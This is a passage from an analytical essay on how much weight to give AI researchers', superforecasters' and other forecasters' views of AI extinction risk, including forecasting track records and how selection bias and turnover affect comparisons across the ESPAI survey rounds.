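But financial interest can push either way. A researcher with shares in an AI company gains from talk of how powerful AI is but loses if governments restrict it. It seems reasonable to give more weight to a statement that involves a personal sacrifice, as Jacob Coxon's resignation did, and less to one that helps sell the product. Academics have interests too, and one company researcher said that people in universities feared losing funding if they talked about these scenarios.

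The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found a further complication when he studied the people who built and used guidance systems for nuclear missiles. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) he described a "certainty trough", a dip in uncertainty among people one step away from the technical work. These people were committed to the programme but relied on what the specialists told them, and they were the most confident. The specialists who produced the technical knowledge were well aware of its weaknesses. People far from the work, or loyal to a rival technology, were also full of doubt.

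The idea suggests that working at an AI company is too crude a measure of closeness. An engineer who designs the billing system hears the company's forecasts at meetings and may simply believe them, while a colleague who trains the models sees how often they fail. The company researchers who saw a clear path might be well-informed insiders, or they might be in the trough. We can't tell which from the interviews, though it is suggestive that one of them expected gradual progress and complained of an "all or nothing view" of self-improvement. MacKenzie was also writing about confidence that a technology works as intended. Doubts about that could make someone more worried about losing control of AI, or less worried that it will become powerful enough to matter.

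Larger surveys don't show a simple pattern either. In ESPAI, industry and university respondents gave the same median answer on extinction. In Field's survey, the industry respondents, about 18 people, were a little more likely than academics to think catastrophic risks are overstated. Neither result describes the few companies at the frontier, where closeness would matter most.

### Forecasting record

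Estimating the chance of an extinction-level outcome is forecasting, so perhaps people who forecast well deserve the most weight. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions about politics and world affairs. Their claim to authority rests on scores that anyone can check, rather than on rank or closeness.

Giving them priority would lower the estimates considerably. In the 2022 tournament run by Karger and colleagues, the 88 superforecasters gave AI a median chance of 0.38% of causing human extinction by 2100, according to the figures that Grace and colleagues quote. The median among experts on AI was 3%, about eight times as high. One might suspect that specialists exaggerate the importance of their own subject, but experts on nuclear and biological risks gave AI a median of 2%, which is much closer to the AI experts' figure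 than to the superforecasters'. (All of these are percentages for a small chance, which the "1 in X" experiment gives us some reason to distrust.)

The weakness of this argument is that superforecasters earned their records on a different kind of question. Most of the events they predicted had plenty of precedents, and the outcomes were known fairly soon. Human extinction has no precedent, and if it happened, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Knowing that dramatic changes usually don't happen is very useful for predicting elections, but it could lead forecasters to misjudge a technology that really is new.

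Superforecasters' record on AI is less impressive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI's progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The two groups on the institute's panel usually agree, but when they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress. Since AI has often progressed faster than both groups expected, this is modest evidence for giving the experts' opinion more weight, at least on the pace of progress.

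The experts haven't done well either. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel about a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. By the time the institute published the results, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already reached 33%. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five and earlier models had solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it sounds, but the forecast was still about five years too slow. Forecasts also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the superforecasters expected at least 60% by 2030, far above the median expert's 33%.

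A more worried group made somewhat better predictions over a single year. The research group Epoch AI checked the predictions 421 people had made in a survey about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, though usually five years or less, and they had mainly found the survey through the organisers' newsletter and social media posts. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that high-level machine intelligence would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

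| Prediction for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics problems solved | 40% | 40.7% |
| Software faults fixed | 88% | 80.9% |
| Simple computer tasks completed | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity challenges solved | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
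| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasts were accurate about test scores but poor about AI's effects on the world. They are enough to refute the idea that people who fear AI must be badly informed about what it can do, although those who fear it did overestimate how many others would come to share their concern. The results are little help in choosing among the forecasters. Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, so a good record over one year doesn't show whose view of the next twenty years to trust.

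### The forecast for unsolved mathematics

Mathematics provides the clearest test so far of the 2023 ESPAI forecasts. Grace's team asked some respondents when AI would be able to take a list of long-standing unsolved problems and "solve one without more input from humans". Their example was the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. VentureBeat reported the combined forecast as 27 years, or a 50% chance by about 2050. The forecast was 22 years for AI to routinely produce new theorems good enough for the top journals.

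The 27-year forecast should have looked strange at the time, because respondents in the same survey gave machines an even chance of doing *every* task better than people by 2047, three years sooner. Respondents probably weren't checking one answer against another, though the two forecasts don't quite contradict each other, since human mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either.

On 20 November 2026, three years after the survey, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge had worked with the company's AI model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that every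 step was valid. OpenAI had already released a solution to another of the seven Millennium problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in September.

Because Alpöge took part, the Riemann proof may not meet the survey's condition that AI needs no more human input. Other results come closer to meeting it. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a paper on mathematical discovery with AI, ten of the 49 open research problems in the FrontierMath collection had been solved by autumn 2026, five of them by AI alone. The survey also asked only when the feat would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it tried. It would be hard to argue now that this is still 24 years away.

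Forecasters did better than the researchers but also expected a longer wait. Metaculus (2024), a forecasting website, asked when an AI system working independently would settle a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median of 17 forecasts was December 2035. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI would kill everyone, remarked that forecasters still expected the Riemann hypothesis to last until 2035 a week before it fell. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the remark. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

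A median date can make a forecast look more wrong than it was. The same Metaculus forecasters gave a 26.5% chance to a date before 2030, so an early solution would have surprised them, but they hadn't ruled it out. One milestone is also a poor basis for grading a survey that covered 39 tasks. But researchers' views on timing have looked unreliable for reasons beyond those in *Thousands of AI Authors*. In 2019, another team resurveyed people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that these repeat respondents' combined date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076. Yet the team's respondents expected many individual milestones sooner than researchers had in 2016, including a bestselling novel by an AI in 2034 instead of 2059.

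### What errors about timing imply about risk

Someone who misjudged when AI would solve a famous math problem may well have misjudged other things about AI. That is a reason to trust the survey's percentages less, but it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. It also doesn't change how many respondents held each view in October 2023.

How much a corrected timeline changes a risk estimate depends on the question. Suppose a researcher thought that high-level machine intelligence had a 60% chance of arriving within 100 years, and that it would then have a 10% chance of causing an extinction-level outcome. They would put the risk over the next 100 years at 6%. If the news from mathematics convinced them that such machines were certain to arrive by then, their estimate would rise to 10%. It would rise further only if they also came to see the machines as more dangerous. Respondents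 to ESPAI's general question had to assume that the machines would exist at some point, so a correction to the date need not change their answers.

When AGI arrives can matter indirectly, because an earlier arrival leaves less time to work out how to control it. Respondents who gave a low chance of catastrophe because they expected decades of preparation have a reason to raise it. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about". Faster progress weakens that argument, but not the view, held by 35%, that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

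Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the Riemann proof. As Mowshowitz quotes him, he expects the methods behind it to work on "anything you can definitely test", including the improvement of AI itself. This argument is about how the technology works, so its strength does not depend on anyone's forecast of a date. A sceptic can reply that much of what matters in the world cannot be tested the way a computer checks a proof, line by line, and that an AI that proves theorems on request has not shown any tendency to pursue other goals.

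People who worry about AI risk can be wrong about dates as well. Half of the 421 forecasters in Epoch AI's analysis expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. If it still doesn't exist in 2031, they will have misjudged the pace of progress, and their critics will be tempted to say they misjudged the danger too.

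## Whether concern has spread: comparing surveys across years

Someone who says that worry about AI is "no longer" fringe is claiming that opinion has changed. To show this, researchers have to ask the same kind of people the same question at least twice.

### When a bias cancels

Repeated surveys have an advantage over single ones, because a bias that stays the same from round to round has little effect on the comparison. Suppose concerned researchers are always twice as likely as others to answer. If the concerned share of respondents rises from 40% to 50%, the true share rises from 25% to 33%. The survey overstates concern by at least 15 percentage points in both rounds, but it correctly shows an increase and puts it at 10 points when the true figure is about 8.

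The bias cancels exactly when we compare odds, as long as concerned people are *r* times as likely to answer as others in both years. The odds of concern among respondents are then *r* times the odds in the field, so *r* drops out when we divide one year's odds by the other's. In the example, the odds grow by a factor of 1.5 both among respondents (from 2:3 to 1:1) and in the field (from 1:3 to 1:2).

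The bias doesn't cancel if *r* changes. If the true share were 30% in both years, an increase in *r* from 1.5 to 2 would raise the share among respondents from 39% to 46%, and concern would seem to be spreading. ESPAI's sampling frame changed between rounds, which could have raised *r*. Publicity about earlier rounds could have raised it too, because it told people what the survey was about before they decided whether to open it. The field also changed as newcomers joined and others left, which can move the average even if nobody changes their mind.

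### The ESPAI series

Grace and colleagues compare three survey rounds. The last three columns show respondents' median and mean estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the year by which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI being developed.

| Round | Authors at | Respondents | Response rate | Median | Mean | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
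| 2016 | NeurIPS and ICML, two machine learning conferences | 352 | 22% | 5% | 9% | 2061 |
| June–August 2022 | The same two | 738 | 17% | 5% | 14% | 2060 |
| October 2023 | The same two, plus ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 9% | 2047 |

The published count for 2016 is 352, but Grace's chart of that round has 355 columns. AI Impacts notes that a few people may have answered a slightly different version of one question in an initial round, so one count may include people the other leaves out. The difference of three people is too small to affect any of the results.

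The definition of a respondent matters more. Grace says three quarters of those who agreed to take the 2016 survey reached the question in the chart. If 355 people answered that question, about 470 must have agreed to take the survey. The 2016 count therefore seems stricter than the 2023 count, in which AI Impacts included anyone who answered at least one question. Under the 2023 rule, the 2016 response rate could be as high as 29%.

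The first two rounds used the same two conferences, but the conferences had grown much larger by the second. The 2016 team contacted 1,634 authors. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the second round went to about 4,271, only half of that year's authors, because another survey team had the other half. Most people invited in 2022 can't have been on the 2016 list. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half had entered it since the first round. Any change in the results could come from this turnover instead of people changing their minds.

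In 2022, AI Impacts also wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 survey or a 2019 survey by another team, so that it could compare "exactly the same samples of researchers over time". This comparison can show whether individuals have become more worried, but it leaves out everyone who joined the field later.

The team behind the 2019 survey invited authors from the same two conferences but reworded many of the questions, including the definition of HLMI, and AI Impacts warns that much of the data isn't directly comparable. The survey's median of 2% for an extremely bad outcome was less than half the 2016 figure, but because of these changes it isn't good evidence that concern fell and then recovered by 2022.

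Publicity is harder to rule out. Grace says that the paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, and the *New York Times* and *The Economist* were among the outlets that cited the 2022 round. So by 2023 more of the people invited may have expected a question about extinction. Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that the median was the same in 2016, when the group was "extremely non-famous". In the 2024 round, only four people mentioned her first name in their written answers. This makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one, because so many people answer 5% that the median can stay the same while opinion shifts on either side of it.

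### Before and after ChatGPT

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first round, reports a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, so at least half of the respondents in 2016 put the chance at 5% or more. If that median is evidence against calling the worry fringe, the evidence existed six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, around the time many people believe AI researchers began to worry. The second round closed almost four months before the release, and the third came eleven months after it.

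On the face of it, researchers became less worried about HLMI after ChatGPT's release, even though they expected it much sooner. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean probability returned to its 2016 level. Over the same fourteen months, the expected date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

I wouldn't make much of the fall. It is too large to be chance, but differences in who responded could explain all of it. If concerned people were 1.5 times as likely as others to respond in 2022 and equally likely in 2023, an unchanged true share of 38% would have produced both results. People leaving the survey early could also account for the fall. Only 559 of the 738 respondents in 2022 answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If everyone who didn't answer was unconcerned, the shares would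 be 36% in 2022 and 37% in 2023.

If a change in who answered was the cause, though, the direct questions about extinction should have shown a fall too, and they hardly moved. The mean for "future AI advances" went from 15.7% to 16.2%, and the mean for "human inability to control" AI from 20.5% to 19.4%. (About 150 people answered each version in 2022, so a real change of four points could be hidden there.)

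The order of the questions may be a better explanation. In 2023, half of the respondents rated a new list of worrying scenarios, including misinformation and inequality, before they answered the general question. The list might have made them think of outcomes that are bad but not catastrophic, and the median for "on balance bad" did rise from 10% to 15%. AI Impacts has published the anonymised answers, so anyone could check whether the half who did not rate the list first answered differently.

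The surveys thus provide no good evidence that worry about extinction became more or less common among these researchers when ChatGPT appeared, even though the public statements changed in 2023.

Expected dates don't show a steady trend either. The forecast for HLMI moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. AI Impacts described this at the time as a timeline about eight years shorter, because the wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37 on its first calculation. Both descriptions are accurate. But of 18 individual tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

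Optimism may have declined. The median chance respondents gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there. The mean fell much less, from 27% to 24% and then 23%, so the halving of the median probably exaggerates the change.

### Support for safety research and for slowing down

The clearest change across the surveys is in what researchers thought was worth doing. The 2016 figures for Stuart Russell's argument about AI systems that carry out requests too literally are approximate.

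| Share of respondents who said that | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| It should get "much more" | 14% | 33% | 34% |
| Russell's argument points to at least a moderately important problem | 67% | 82% | 86% |
| That problem is at least as valuable to work on as others in AI | 33% | 60% | 70% |
| An argument that AI will rapidly speed up its own progress has at least an even chance of being right | 51% | 54% | 53% |

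Most of the rise in support for safety research came before ChatGPT's release, between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, which recruited from the same venues and asked nearly identical questions. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016 and 263 in 2022, but the 19-point rise is about twice the margin of error for a difference between groups of that size. Non-response could explain the whole rise only if supporters' willingness to answer, relative to everyone else's, had more than doubled in six years. That seems unlikely, so I think the change is real, although turnover in the field may have caused much of it.

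Respondents in 2022 were much more likely than those in 2016 to call the problem serious and worth working on, but the median probability they gave to the worst outcome, such as human extinction, was the same. They were also barely more likely to expect a runaway acceleration. In 2022, 59% said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 55% in 2023.

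People can also want more safety research while wanting AI to advance quickly. Grace's team first asked about the pace of progress in 2023, and 675 people answered. Of these, 35% said they would feel most optimistic with slower progress and 38% with faster progress, a difference within the margin of error. More chose "much faster" (16%) than "much slower" (5%). The question told respondents to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally. One might have expected this to increase support for slowing down, because it removes the common objection that a less careful rival would take the lead.

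Sandle reported on 7 November 2026 that more than half of the researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This doesn't establish a rise from ESPAI's 35%, because ESPAI didn't offer stopping as an answer. A comparison would also require both surveys to have invited similar groups of people and had similar response rates.

### What answers from 2023 and 2024 can say about December 2026

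Grace ran a fourth round of ESPAI in 2024, but at the end of October 2025 she still described its results as "coming soon". The newest answers in the series above are from October 2023.

Surveys also age while researchers analyse them. O'Donovan and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, using answers from the summer of 2024. When Tech Brew covered the results in April 2025, it already cautioned that the answers predated reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply.

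Survey answers about timing go out of date fastest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, published in April 2026, gives 2047 as AI researchers' estimate for high-level machine intelligence, based on answers that were then two and a half years old. Stephanie Chan, who has worked in AI for a decade and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that the speed of progress had surprised her "again and again", even though she constantly updated her predictions.

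Answers about risk have been far more stable, at least up to 2023. But that was more than three years ago, and many of the people now publishing at these conferences must have joined the field since. The July statement and the September warnings came from people inside the companies, but they are lists of names and can't show how opinion has changed.

We can still estimate how much opinion must have changed for the 2023 results to be misleading. If the 38% was accurate and the same people are still in the field, nearly three quarters of the concerned researchers would have to change their minds for concern to become rare, say one researcher in ten. Concern would become a majority view if only about a fifth of the others became concerned. That second change is easier to imagine after the progress of 2026, but researchers didn't become more worried in 2023, when they brought their forecasts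 forward by 13 years.
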